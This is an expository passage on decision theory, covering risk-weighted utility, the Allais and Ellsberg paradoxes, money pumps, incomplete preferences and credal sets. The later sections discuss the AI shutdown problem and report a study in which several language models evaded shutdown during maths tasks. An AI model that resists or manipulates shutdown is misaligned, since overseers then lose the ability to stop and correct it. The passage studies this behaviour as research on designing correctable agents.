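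Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, notes that John Quiggin published the same formula in 1982 to describe behaviour. Easwaran shows that it respects stochastic dominance: the agent prefers one gamble to another if the first gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of utility and a better chance of reaching some level. Allowing r to take infinite values extends the theory to agents that give the worst outcome priority over everything else when they compare gambles.

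### Savage's second thoughts

Savage decided his own answer was a mistake after he restated the gambles as a draw from 100 numbered tickets. *REU maximizers choose dominated options* uses the same method to argue against Buchak's theory.

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| B | nothing | 5 million | 1 million |
| C | 1 million | 1 million | nothing |
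| D | nothing | 5 million | nothing |

A and B pay the same on tickets 12 to 100, and so do C and D. On the other eleven tickets, A is identical to C and B to D. Savage therefore switched from D to C and wrote that he had "corrected an error". Conlisk's experiment gives his reasoning some support, since presenting the gambles in stages cut the share of people violating expected utility from 50% to 28%. Dietrich and colleagues find Savage's reasoning a sound way for a person to revise a preference, but deny that it entitles economists to treat other people's choices as errors. Someone who cares about the gamble as a whole can reply that tickets 12 to 100 do matter, because they determine whether ticket 1 is a rare disaster or one of ninety losing tickets.

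Other defenders of expected utility accept these choices but describe the outcomes differently. Getting nothing from B means having passed up a certain million, while getting nothing from D does not. If these are different outcomes, they can have different utilities, and the contradiction disappears. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) makes this precise by letting utility depend on what the agent would have received from the other option, and shows that the common ratio choices then satisfy independence. But a theorist who may redescribe outcomes freely can reconcile any choice with expected utility. The agent may also have to rank impossible prizes, such as regret at passing up a certain million when nobody offered one.

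### Choices in sequence

Another defence of independence considers agents that make choices in sequence. Suppose the agent in Buchak's table chooses between A and B only after hearing whether the ticket is among the first eleven. If it is not, the agent gets 1 million either way. If it is, the agent will gamble, because it values a 10/11 chance of 5 million at 2 × (10/11)² = 1.65 and a certain million at 1. But planning to gamble in that case amounts to choosing B, which the agent values at 0.9901 before the announcement, below the 1 it gives to A.

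The agent would therefore rather commit to A without hearing the announcement, and would give up as much as 0.0099 units of utility to avoid this free information. Good's theorem rules out this behavior for a maximizer of expected utility. With the same utilities, such a maximizer would choose B from the start, and the announcement would not change that choice.

An agent with Allais's preferences can lose money if it does not look ahead. In an example by the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky on Read the Sequences, a game has a 34% chance of going ahead, and a switch then decides the prize. Setting A pays $24,000, and setting B gives a 33/34 chance of $27,000. Before the game, the agent pays a penny to move the switch from A to B, because it prefers a 33% chance of $27,000 to a 34% chance of $24,000. If the game goes ahead, it pays another penny to move the switch back to the certain $24,000.

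An agent can avoid this loss through *sophisticated choice*, which means predicting what it will prefer later and choosing now with that in mind. Such an agent foresees that it would move the switch back, so it keeps its first penny. But the switch then stays at A, which the agent likes less than B, and it would pay someone to lock the switch at B. In *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory*, Gustafsson examines the general objection that anyone who violates independence must act against their own preference in some sequence of choices.

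*Resolute choice* avoids both problems. A resolute agent picks the best plan at the outset and keeps to it, so it would set the switch to B and leave it there. It could also listen to the announcement about the tickets and still take the million. Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) defends a money pump against agents that violate independence and argues against resolute choice. The LessWrong post *Why you must maximize expected utility* also gives a reason to doubt resolute choice: if an agent wants to save as many lives as possible, it is hard to see why the better plan at 12:01 should depend on what options it had at 11:59. A resolute agent can answer that it still cares about the whole gamble it chose, including the parts that did not happen. Asking whether that is reasonable is close to asking whether to accept independence in the first place, so the sequential argument is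 unlikely to persuade someone who rejects the axiom for Buchak's reasons.

### The long-run argument

An older defence of expected utility does not use the independence axiom. By the law of large numbers, if an agent takes the same gamble many times, its average payoff will almost certainly be close to the expected value. An agent that always picks the higher expected utility should therefore do better in the long run. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this argument requires the trials to be independent, and often they are not. For example, a failed course of antibiotics makes the next course more likely to fail. The argument also requires utilities to add up across trials, and they do not for someone who values each extra million less than the last.

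Wilkinson's *Can risk aversion survive the long run?* examines a modern version of the argument, due mainly to Johanna Thoma, that uses resolute choice against Buchak. A resolute agent judges a lifetime of decisions as one large gamble, in which individual risks tend to cancel out. Suppose a donor can cure one person of blindness for certain or take a 1% chance of curing 101. The risky donation has a slightly higher expected value, 1.01 cures. Wilkinson proves that, given enough repetitions, a risk-weighted agent with a continuous r will prefer always choosing the option with the higher expected value. The same holds for many agents that maximize the expectation of a curved utility function. If utility is the square root of the number cured, the agent prefers always taking the risk once the series reaches about 2,540 donations.

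For r(p) = p², the agent switches to the risky donations only when the series reaches about 320,000 donations. Wilkinson mistakenly puts the switch at 11. With this r, the value of a series is the average of the lower total from two independent runs, so 11 risky donations are worth about 1.1, while 11 safe ones are worth 11. The corrected figure strengthens Wilkinson's conclusion that risk aversion can persist over many repeated choices. If two options have equal expected values, such as one cure for certain and a coin toss for two or none, an agent with a convex r never becomes indifferent between them, however often it repeats the choice.

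Many important decisions happen only once. Thoma suggests that the many other gambles in a life can serve as repetitions, and Wilkinson proves that they do if there are enough of them. But for any fixed number of later gambles, some decisions have stakes too high for those gambles to average out. Wilkinson's examples include Harry Truman's decision to use nuclear weapons and Norman Borlaug's decision to develop new breeds of wheat. People choosing a career are often in a similar position, since they will experience one outcome rather than the average of many.

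## Options that cannot be compared and goals with absolute priority

Buchak's agent gives up independence but can still rank any two gambles. Other theories drop completeness, so that the agent cannot rank some pairs of options, or continuity, so that no amount of one good makes up for losing another. Researchers have proposed both changes as ways to build AI systems that let people switch them off.

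### Indifference and incomparability

An agent with no preference between two options may find them equally good, or it may be unable to compare them. Elliott Thornley's essay *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) distinguishes these cases by whether slightly improving one option would create a preference for it. Someone choosing between two pots of ten dollar bills is indifferent, because they would prefer either pot if it had one more bill. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still have no preference if a dollar is added to the egg. The egg and the album are then incomparable for that person, who can still pick one, perhaps at random.

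Here the incomparability comes from the agent's values, though it can also come from unclear probabilities. No single utility function can represent the agent's values, because it would have to give the album the same utility as both the egg alone and the egg with a dollar, although the agent prefers the egg with a dollar.

### Sets of utility functions

A set of utility functions can represent such preferences. The agent finds lottery L at least as good as lottery M only if every function u in the set U agrees:

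$$L \succsim M \iff \sum_x L(x)\,u(x) \ge \sum_x M(x)\,u(x)\ \text{ for every } u \in U$$

*A Maximum Theorem for Incomplete Preferences* (2020) credits this representation to Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, who published it in 2004. In *The shape of incomplete preferences*, Nau drops completeness from a theory that derives both probabilities and utilities. This yields a set of expected utilities in which the value of an outcome may vary with the state. Nau needs a stronger axiom about stable tastes to turn this into a set of ordinary pairs, each with one probability distribution and one utility function.

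Suppose the set contains two utility functions. One gives the egg 10 and the album 6, the other gives the egg 6 and the album 10, and both add 0.01 for each dollar. With an extra dollar, the egg is still better on only one function, but with an extra $500 it is better on both.

Suppose there is also a painting worth 7 on both functions. The agent cannot compare it with the egg or the album. But a coin toss between the egg and the album has expected utility 8 on both functions, so the agent prefers the toss to the painting, even though it prefers neither the egg nor the album to the painting. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) treats this as a defect. The paper proves that, if preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of outcomes, independence conflicts with a principle that rules out such cases, and it suggests giving up independence.

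Another puzzle arises if a coin toss decides which of two closed boxes holds the egg and which the album, and someone then adds a dollar to the left box. However the coin landed, the agent does not prefer the contents of the left box to those of the right. But the left box offers the same chances of the same prizes as the right box, plus a dollar. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* argues that the agent must take the left box. A set of utility functions gives the same answer, since the left box is worth 8.01 on both functions and the right box is worth 8.

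### A money pump against incompleteness

In 1997 the philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump that works on incomplete preferences instead of cyclic ones. The agent starts with the egg and a dollar. A trader offers to swap them for the album, and the agent may accept, because it does not prefer the egg and the dollar to the album. The trader then offers the egg alone for the album, and the agent may accept again. If it accepts both offers, it loses a dollar, and this can happen even if it knew both offers in advance.

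The agent's preferences permit these trades but do not require them. Thornley's essay proposes preventing the loss with a policy of never choosing an option worse than one the agent has already turned down. Under this policy, an agent that has given up the egg and the dollar refuses the egg alone and keeps the album.

This policy never makes the agent act against a preference if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent turned down A, and the policy therefore ruled out B, which is worse than A, leaving only C, which is worse than B. Then B and C would both be worse than A, and an agent that looked ahead would have taken A at the start. However, the policy makes choices depend on history, since an agent that had never held the dollar could swap the album for the egg.

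### Do coherence theorems require expected utility?

Writers on AI risk have often argued that capable AI systems will maximize expected utility because any other agent needlessly gives up things it values. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* draws this conclusion from a large family of "coherence theorems", and adds that people might be unable to detect any remaining inconsistencies in a machine much more intelligent than they are.

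*There are no coherence theorems* replies that none of the theorems usually cited has this conclusion. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Savage's both assume completeness, and neither is about losses. Sure-loss arguments constrain credences but not preferences, and Cox's theorem is only about beliefs. The complete class theorem comes closest. A policy is undominated if no other policy does better in some circumstances and at least as well in all the rest. The theorem shows that the undominated policies are those that maximize expected utility for some prior that gives every circumstance a positive probability. But it also assumes complete and transitive preferences. Gustafsson's money pumps for the other axioms assume completeness too.

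A commenter objected that all theorems have premises, and offered a short theorem about money pumps. It applies to an agent that sets a price on every switch between possible worlds and never pays on balance for a round trip. If the agent would pay to move from world 1 to world 2 and from world 2 to world 3, it must demand payment to move from world 3 to world 1. The commenter acknowledged that an agent with a price for every switch already has complete preferences. Thornley replied that the theorem only rules out cycles, and does not show that an agent must maximize expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. They eventually agreed on the mathematics, but the commenter still thought that others had made the point before, and that arguments about AI risk need a separate reason to expect AI systems to have goals.

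Wentworth and Lorell, in *Why Not Subagents?*, try to supply the missing argument for completeness. In their example, John and David share a pizza and swap it for another only if both prefer the new one. John ranks pepperoni above mushroom and mushroom above anchovy, while David ranks anchovy above pepperoni and pepperoni above mushroom. As a pair they prefer pepperoni to mushroom but cannot compare anchovy with either. Both can gain from a contract in which John stops vetoing swaps from mushroom to anchovy and David stops vetoing swaps from anchovy to pepperoni.

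Suppose they start with a plain cheese pizza, which both like least, and receive two offers, each equally likely to be mushroom, pepperoni or anchovy.

| Final pizza | Without the contract | With the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2/9 | 1/9 |
| Anchovy | 3/9 | 3/9 |
| Pepperoni | 4/9 | 5/9 |

The contract turns some of the chance of mushroom into a chance of pepperoni, and gives the pair a complete ranking. Other offers might also change the chance of anchovy, so Wentworth and Lorell let John and David each give up their veto with probabilities chosen to keep that chance the same. They conclude that any agent with preferences like the pair's has a reason to complete them.

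The argument depends on the pair ignoring future offers when they decide on a swap but considering them when they sign the contract, a mismatch that Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) studies agents that look ahead throughout. They compare whole plans, discard any plan that another one beats, and rule out plans that were already beaten at an earlier stage. The paper proves that such an agent never follows a dominated plan, even under uncertainty, if it knows the structure of its choices and has no preference cycle that includes a strict preference. By this standard, vetoing every swap between incomparable pizzas was a bad plan, but the agent can avoid it without ranking anchovy against the others.

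Once the agent has settled on a plan, an observer may still find that its choices fit a single utility function. The paper compares the agent to a mule that cannot rank hay against water. After the mule sets off towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but it could equally well have chosen the water. If options appear that the agent had never considered, its past choices can start to restrict its later ones. The paper proves that this effect is limited in settings without chance events, however many choices the agent faces.

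### Continuity, priority and unlimited utility

An agent with lexicographic utility can violate the continuity axiom. Its utility is a list of numbers in order of priority. The agent compares options by the first number and uses the second only to break ties, as a dictionary orders words by their first letter and then by their second.

Suppose a robot ranks options by two numbers. The first is 1 if it obeys an instruction and 0 if it doesn't, and the second is the value of its work. It prefers the option with the higher expected first number and uses the expected second number only to break ties. From best to worst, its options are obeying and doing good work (1, 10), obeying and doing nothing (1, 0), and disobeying (0, 1000). Continuity requires some gamble between the best and worst options to be better than the middle one. But any such gamble has an expected first number below 1, so it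 is worse than obeying and doing nothing. The robot's preferences therefore violate continuity, though they satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence. Mathematicians call such preferences non-Archimedean, because no number of repetitions of the smaller good adds up to the larger one.

Continuity is also hard to reconcile with utilities that can grow without limit. In the St Petersburg gamble, which Daniel Bernoulli discussed in 1738, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The prize is £2 if that happens on the first toss, £4 on the second, £8 on the third and so on. Each possible length of the game adds £1 to the expected payoff, which is therefore infinite. Bernoulli made utility the logarithm of wealth, which means someone with no other money would value the game at £4.

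This solution fails if utility has no upper limit, because the prizes can then grow fast enough for their utilities to be 2, 4, 8 and so on. The game then has infinite expected utility, and so does a one-in-a-billion chance of playing it. Independence requires the agent to prefer the game to that tiny chance, but the agent cannot. It also prefers the tiny chance to any certain prize, which violates continuity. Every prize has finite utility, so a player who has just won would always give up the winnings to play again.

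A ceiling on utility removes these problems. The game is worth 10.95 with a ceiling of 1,000, and only 20.9 with a ceiling of a million. However, an agent close to its ceiling has little left to gain. At 999 out of 1,000, it would refuse an even chance of losing 2 points or winning a prize of any size, because it could gain at most 1 point.

### The shutdown theorems

The shutdown problem is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to cause or prevent the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves three theorems about why this is hard.

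In the setting of the First Theorem, the agent can change the chance that someone presses the button. Suppose the chance is 50% if the agent leaves the button alone, 10% if it tries to prevent the press and 90% if it tries to cause it. An agent that prefers to keep running will choose prevention, and one that prefers to shut down will try to cause the press. The proof assumes that:

- the agent's preferences are transitive and do not depend on which other options are available;
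- it thinks at least one step ahead;
- it prefers a higher chance of the better of two lotteries, and does not mind how probability is divided between equally good ones;
- it does not care about tampering with the button in itself, and tampering affects only the chance of a press.

The Second Theorem shows why a useful agent can rarely be neutral about the button if its preferences are complete and transitive. For example, an agent that gathers facts might find from 0 to 5 of them in either a short run or a long one, and prefer more facts among runs of the same length. That gives 36 pairs of a short run and a long run. Because its preferences are complete, the agent is indifferent between any two runs when it prefers neither, and changing the number of facts in either run would break the tie. Each short run can therefore tie with at most one long run, so the agent has a preference about when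 it shuts down in at least 30 of the 36 pairs.

By the Third Theorem, even a slightly patient agent will sometimes accept a loss to control the button. Suppose the fact-gatherer prefers finding 5 facts now and 9 later to finding 6 now and 6 later, and prefers 6 now and 6 later to finding 6 now and then shutting down. It will then give up a fact now to avoid the shutdown.

Thornley's proposed solution is to train agents to have incomplete preferences, with preferences between runs of the same length but none between runs of different lengths. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes an attempt by Cullen and colleagues to do this by training agents to collect coins on a grid where a button extended the run. The agents learned to choose the length of the run nearly at random and to collect almost as many coins as each length allowed. Thorstad objects that if a short run offers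 one coin and a longer run offers a hundred, such an agent still takes each half the time. But an agent that always took the longer run would have the kind of problematic preference described in the First Theorem.

Thorstad also questions the assumption that the agent does not care about tampering. A request to shut down is evidence that carrying on may end badly, and an agent that cares about what people want will not be indifferent to defying them. Thornley sets this possibility aside because developers could not be confident that they had trained a strong and general enough aversion to tampering.

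In a study by Schlatter and colleagues that Thorstad reviews, 13 language models worked through maths problems after learning that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, evaded shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. Instructing them to allow shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply.

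### An assistant that learns what a person wants

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) treats shutdown as part of a wider problem. It builds on a game by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in which an assistant tries to maximize a person's utility but must learn it from the person's choices. The assistant has a proposal that would replace the person's current plan. It can carry out the proposal, do nothing or defer to the person. If it defers, the person either approves the proposal or switches the assistant off and keeps the current plan.

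Suppose the current plan is worth 0. The table compares an assistant that is certain the proposal is worth 1 with one that thinks it equally likely to be worth 6 or −4. For simplicity, we assume the person's error rate is the same whatever the stakes.

| Assistant's belief | Acts at once | Defers to someone who never errs | Defers to someone who errs 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain of 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
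| 6 or −4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The same pattern holds in general. Deferring to a person who never errs is always at least as good as acting alone. If the person sometimes errs, deferring can be best only if the assistant is uncertain of the person's utility, and even then it is not always best. In the example, the uncertain assistant should act at once if the person errs more than 40% of the time. Good's theorem does not apply because the person's decision is final, so the assistant cannot disregard a mistaken answer.

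In the main version of the model, the person has a single utility function, errors are random and more likely when two options are close in value, and asking carries no penalty. If asking does carry a penalty, an assistant without uncertainty never defers, even to a perfect judge. Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in which an assistant saw 30 noisy choices. An assistant that kept only its best estimate of the person's utility never deferred. Assistants using three approximate Bayesian methods all deferred in some cases and made similar decisions.

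The result also depends on what the person and the assistant each know. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), both have private information, and giving either of them more information can make the assistant defer less.

### Forced choices between incomparable options

Developers often train language models on people's choices between two answers, without letting people say that the answers can't be compared. Benavoli and colleagues model a person who has two utility functions and, when forced to choose, averages them with weights that vary slightly with each choice.

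Suppose option x is better than y by 3 on one function and worse by 2 on the other. If the weight on the first function averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the person picks x about 84% of the time and y otherwise. If x were better on both functions, the person would always pick it. An assistant that assumes a single utility function would interpret these reversals as errors. If it is also certain of that function, the earlier result implies that it will never defer.

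They recommend letting people report that they cannot compare two options, and having the assistant learn several utility functions. Deferring to a person who makes no errors is then never worse than acting alone, whichever of those functions is used to judge the outcome. The proof does not show that every safe assistant needs to learn several functions, because an assistant that mistook the trade-offs for errors but remained uncertain about the person's utility could still defer.

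### Giving the shutdown instruction priority

For shutdown, Benavoli and colleagues require the assistant to stop when told to stop, continue when told to continue, and rank tasks the same way whether or not it shuts down. If preferences are complete and transitive and the last condition holds in both directions, total utility is the value of stopping or continuing plus the value of the task. The assistant can then meet the other two conditions for every task only if the value of stopping depends on the instruction, which in practice means it gets a bonus for obeying.

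The bonus for obedience has to exceed anything the assistant could gain by disobeying. A bonus of 100 is enough if disobeying would let the assistant finish one task worth 60, but not if it would let the assistant finish two. An infinite bonus would make every obedient option equally good, so the assistant would have no reason to do its work well. Lexicographic utility avoids both problems by comparing options on obedience first and using the task only to break ties.

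Lexicographic priority is necessary only if the possible gains have no known limit. If each step is worth at most 60 and the assistant discounts later steps by a factor of 0.9, its total gain cannot exceed 600, so a bonus of 601 would outweigh any possible gain.

The proposal also doesn't fully answer Thornley, whose agents can influence whether anyone presses the button. Benavoli and colleagues take the instruction as given. Their assistant scores equally well on obedience whether it continues when told to continue or stops when told to stop. If it could influence the instruction, the value of its task would break the tie, and it would usually try to avoid being told to stop. They acknowledge leaving out actions over time, such as giving something up now to be able to manipulate the button later.

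The main objection to lexicographic goals is that, under uncertainty, the top goal would determine almost every choice. Benavoli and colleagues give the example of a robot whose highest rule is not to kill. Every drive carries some chance of a fatal accident, so the robot may refuse to fetch a coffee by car. A one-in-a-billion difference in the chance of a death would outweigh any difference in how well the robot did its work, and almost every action changes that chance slightly.

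They reply that a shutdown instruction is clearer than a rule against killing, and that engineers can prepare for its consequences, as when a pilot takes over from an autopilot. But an assistant can mishear even a clear instruction. If asking again always made it slightly more certain of what it had been told, it would keep asking and never start work.

Ignoring very small differences in the top goal does not solve the problem either. Suppose the robot ignores any difference in risk below one in a million. It could then accept a long series of changes, each improving its work and adding half a millionth to the risk of a death. After enough changes, it would prefer the option it started with to the one it had reached, so its preferences are cyclic.

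## Representing ignorance with sets of probabilities

Buchak's agent and an agent with incomplete preferences can both hold a single credence in each event. In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described a pattern of choices that no single probability distribution can explain.

### Ellsberg's urn

An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball at random. There are four bets, each of which pays £1 if it wins and nothing if it loses.

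| Bet | Wins if the ball is | Number of winning balls |
|---|---|---|
| I | red | 30 |
| II | blue | 0 to 60 |
| III | red or yellow | 30 to 90 |
| IV | blue or yellow | 60 |

Many people prefer I to II and IV to III, each time choosing the bet whose chance of winning they know (1/3 for I and 2/3 for IV). Let r, b and y be an agent's credences in red, blue and yellow. Preferring I to II requires r > b, but preferring IV to III requires b + y > r + y, and so b > r. No probability distribution satisfies both conditions.

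A differently shaped utility curve cannot explain these choices, because every bet has the same two payoffs. Buchak's risk function cannot explain them either, since an agent that uses it never prefers the smaller of two chances of the same prize. The choices also violate Savage's sure-thing principle, because the two pairs of bets differ only in what they pay if the ball is yellow. In that case, I pays the same as II, and III pays the same as IV. If the ball is not yellow, I pays the same as III, and II pays the same as IV.

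Experimenters disagree about how common the pattern is. Jörg Oechssler and Alex Roomets reviewed 39 experiments and found that, on average, slightly more than half of subjects were averse to ambiguity, according to *An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion* (2022). *Decision Theory with a Hilbert Space as Possibility Space* (2017) gives the median as 59%. The rate depends heavily on the experiment's design. Ellsberg also described a choice between two urns, one with equal numbers of two colours and one with an unknown mixture. In *Ambiguity attitudes, framing, and consistency*, Voorhoeve, Binmore and colleagues (2016) cite an average of 66% across ten studies with two urns, but only 27% across seven with the single urn.

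Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve (2012), in *How much ambiguity aversion?*, varied the share of red cards in decks to estimate where each subject became indifferent between I and II, and between III and IV. About a third of the results fitted equal credences in the two unknown colours, and a model with only modest aversion to ambiguity fitted the data well. Subjects counted as averse only if they avoided ambiguity in both pairs. If the researchers had looked only at the first pair, up to 73% of the results would have suggested strong aversion.

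Experimenters often ask subjects several questions and pay for one chosen at random, which may also hide some ambiguity aversion. Someone who bets on red from an unknown bag in one question and on blue from the same bag in another then has an even chance of winning, whatever the bag contains. In *Randomize at your own Risk* (Baillon, Halevy and Li, 2021), about half of subjects chose a known bag over an unknown one with a slightly larger prize when they made a single choice. Only 25% to 29% did so consistently when they made several choices and a die decided which one counted.

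Other data also suggest that people differ. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) analysed how 154 people divided money among three assets, only one of which paid off with a known probability. A model of ambiguity aversion fitted 42.9% of them better, and a model with a single probability distribution fitted 44.8% better. Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann tested more than 500 people and found ambiguity aversion when the bets involved moderately likely gains, but neutrality or ambiguity seeking when they involved losses or unlikely prizes. Voorhoeve and colleagues found no such change when they presented their bets as losses.

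### Suspicion of a rigged bet

A defender of single distributions can explain the choices in Ellsberg's example by supposing that the subject is suspicious. If the person who filled the urn wants to avoid paying, it will contain few blue balls when blue wins and few yellow balls when red or yellow wins. The subject then has a different distribution for each choice, and bets I and IV are the better ones.

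*Ambiguity Attitudes* (Charness, Karni and Levin, 2012) tested this by letting 272 students choose which colour to bet on, so that nobody could have rigged the urn against their colour. Only 8.1% were averse to ambiguity, and 60.2% were neutral. In a second group, where the experimenters named the colour that competed with red, about 24% were averse. In *Is ambiguity aversion a preference?* (Chen, 2024), other subjects filled the urn, so the experimenter no longer knew more than the person betting, and people then preferred the ambiguous bet. The pattern also weakened in *What I Disbelieve* (Go and Anderson, 2026), where people graded their disbelief in statements about an urn instead of betting on it.

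But suspicion does not fully explain why people avoid ambiguous urns. Chen describes an experiment in which Oechssler and Roomets filled an urn by dropping balls through a box of nails that volunteers had hammered in without knowing why. Most subjects still avoided the ambiguous urn.

*A Two-Ball Ellsberg Paradox* (Jabarian and Lazarus, 2022) gives an even clearer case. Its 708 American subjects won if two balls, drawn with replacement from the same urn, had the same colour. If a share q of the balls is red, the chance of a match is q² + (1 − q)². This is 1/2 for an even mixture and higher for any other, so an urn with an unknown mixture offered at least as good a chance of winning, whatever its mixture. Even so, 55% preferred the urn they knew to be evenly mixed.

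That result counts against theories of ambiguity as much as it does against the suspicion theory. Someone who prepares for the worst mixture has no reason to avoid the unknown urn, because its worst case is as good as the known urn. In *An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion*, 18 of 27 subjects made another choice that the classical models of ambiguity aversion rule out. People's behaviour is therefore weak evidence for any one alternative to the standard theory, and the case for using sets of probabilities rests mainly on arguments about which beliefs evidence justifies.

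### Credal sets

A credal set is a set P of probability distributions that together represent one agent's beliefs. For Ellsberg's urn, it contains every distribution in which red has probability 1/3, blue has a probability from 0 to 2/3, and yellow has the rest. A gamble f then has a range of expected values. The lower expectation is the smallest of these and the upper expectation is the largest:

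$$\underline{E}(f)=\min_{p\in P}\sum_s p(s)\,f(s)\qquad\qquad \overline{E}(f)=\max_{p\in P}\sum_s p(s)\,f(s)$$

An event's lower and upper probabilities are the lower and upper expectations of a bet that pays 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise.

| Bet | Lower expectation | Upper expectation |
|---|---|---|
| I: red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| II: blue | 0 | 2/3 |
| III: red or yellow | 1/3 | 1 |
| IV: blue or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

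An agent that ranks bets by their lower expectations, which is one of several possible rules, prefers I to II and IV to III.

The set contains more information than the ranges for the separate colours. Blue and yellow each have a lower probability of 0, but "blue or yellow" has a lower probability of 2/3, because the probabilities of blue and yellow add up to 2/3 in every distribution in the set.

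Theorists disagree about what the set represents. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix*, I. J. Good is usually interpreted as holding that an agent has precise probabilities but only imperfect access to them. The philosopher Isaac Levi thought that an agent could know its own mind perfectly and still judge that the evidence did not justify a single number. Only Levi's reading makes Ellsberg's choices rational, because on Good's reading the agent has a hidden distribution, and no single distribution favours both I and IV.

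A precise Bayesian can represent the same ignorance with a higher-order distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible mixture. If every number of blue balls from 0 to 60 is equally likely, the average is 30, so the credence in blue is 30/90, or 1/3. The expected utility of a single bet depends only on this average, so the agent should be indifferent between I and II.

Howard Raiffa offered a related argument in 1961. Anyone who dislikes bet II can toss a coin to decide whether to bet on blue or yellow. The chance of winning is then exactly 1/3 whatever the mixture, the same as for red, so it makes no sense to pay extra for red. An agent with a credal set can agree that the bet is worth 1/3 before the coin is tossed. But once the coin has landed, the agent holds an ordinary bet on blue or on yellow. If it ranks bets by their lower expectations, it will pay to exchange that bet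 for one on red.

### Buying and selling prices

The statistician Peter Walley interpreted lower and upper expectations as prices in *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991). A gamble's lower expectation is the most the agent would pay for it, and its upper expectation is the least the agent would sell it for. If the stakes are small enough that utility rises in proportion to money, the agent would pay nothing for a £1 ticket on blue and would sell one only for 67p or more. It would not trade at any price in between.

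An agent with a single distribution always finds at least one side of a bet acceptable. If buying a ticket has an expected gain of −5p, selling it at the same price has an expected gain of 5p. The usual sure-loss argument assumes that every agent is like this.

Without that assumption, the agent is still safe from a sure loss. Under any distribution p in its credal set, every purchase at or below the lower expectation and every sale at or above the upper expectation has an expected gain of at least zero. Any collection of these trades therefore also has an expected gain of at least zero under p, so it cannot lose in every state.

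Avoiding a sure loss is only a minimal requirement. Suppose an agent would pay up to 30p for a ticket on red, 30p for one on blue and 50p for one on "red or blue". It faces no sure loss, because all three purchases are favourable if each colour has probability 1/3. But it would pay 60p for the first two tickets, which together pay exactly what the third does. Walley's theory rules this out by requiring buying prices to have three properties:

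- The price of a gamble is at least its smallest payoff.
- The price of two gambles together is at least the sum of their separate prices.
- Multiplying every payoff by a positive number multiplies the price by the same number.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal appendix* states the main theorem, that prices have these properties if and only if they are the lower expectations of some credal set. This is the counterpart of the sure-loss theorem for single distributions. Its premises are weaker, and so is its conclusion, because different sets can produce the same prices. For the urn, a set containing only the two extreme distributions, one with no blue balls and one with no yellow balls, gives the same prices as the full set.

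The choice between such sets can still matter. Levi required a credal set to include every weighted average of its members, as possible compromises between them. Suppose one expert gives events X and Y a probability of 1/3 each, another gives them 2/3 each, and both consider the events independent. Averaging the two distributions equally gives each event a probability of 1/2 but gives "X and Y" 5/18, which is more than the 1/4 that independence would require. The events are therefore correlated under the average, although neither expert believes they are. A set that contains only the two experts' distributions preserves both their disagreement and their shared belief in independence.

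### The weight of evidence

Suppose an agent has seen one coin land heads in 50 of 100 tosses and has never seen a second coin tossed. A precise Bayesian will probably have a credence of 0.5 in heads for both. James Joyce says the evidence in the two cases has the same balance but different weight. Balance is how far the evidence favours one side, and weight is how much evidence there is. With a credal set, the agent can give heads a narrow range of probabilities around 0.5 for the first coin and the full range from 0 to 1 for the second.

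Precise Bayesians reply that the difference appears in the credence's resilience, meaning how little it moves when new evidence arrives. If the agent began by treating every possible bias as equally likely, seeing heads on the next toss raises its credence in heads from 0.5 to 0.505 for the tested coin, but from 0.5 to 0.667 for the untested one. So if the agent could watch one toss before choosing a side, it should prefer the untested coin, because it would then have a 66.7% chance of guessing the next toss correctly instead of 50.5%.

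But a single bet made now has the same expected utility on either coin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that resilience therefore cannot justify a preference for betting on the tested coin. A precise Bayesian may deny that there is any reason for that preference.

The width of a credal set is an imperfect measure of the weight of evidence. If two equally reliable witnesses say that a coin is biased, one towards heads and the other towards tails, the agent has more evidence but may still need a wide range of probabilities for heads. New evidence can even widen the range, which is called *dilation*. Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin proposed ranking the distributions in the set by reliability. They compare a tennis match between two unknown players with one in which the agent knows that one player is much better but not which. In the first match, many probabilities that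 the first server will win are about equally reliable, while in the second, those near 0 and 1 are the most reliable.

Wide sets also allow an agent to suspend judgement. In an example by the philosopher Adam Elga, a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. How confident should you be that the next object will be toothpaste? No number is an obvious answer, whereas a precise Bayesian can say that 0.5 expresses suspended judgement about a coin.

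The principle of indifference gave the airport traveller different answers, depending on whether it was applied to times or speeds. A credal set avoids the conflict, because the set of all distributions over times between one and two hours is also the set of all distributions over the corresponding speeds. However, the probability that 90 minutes is enough then ranges from 0 to 1, which doesn't help the traveller decide when to leave.

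### Unknown correlations

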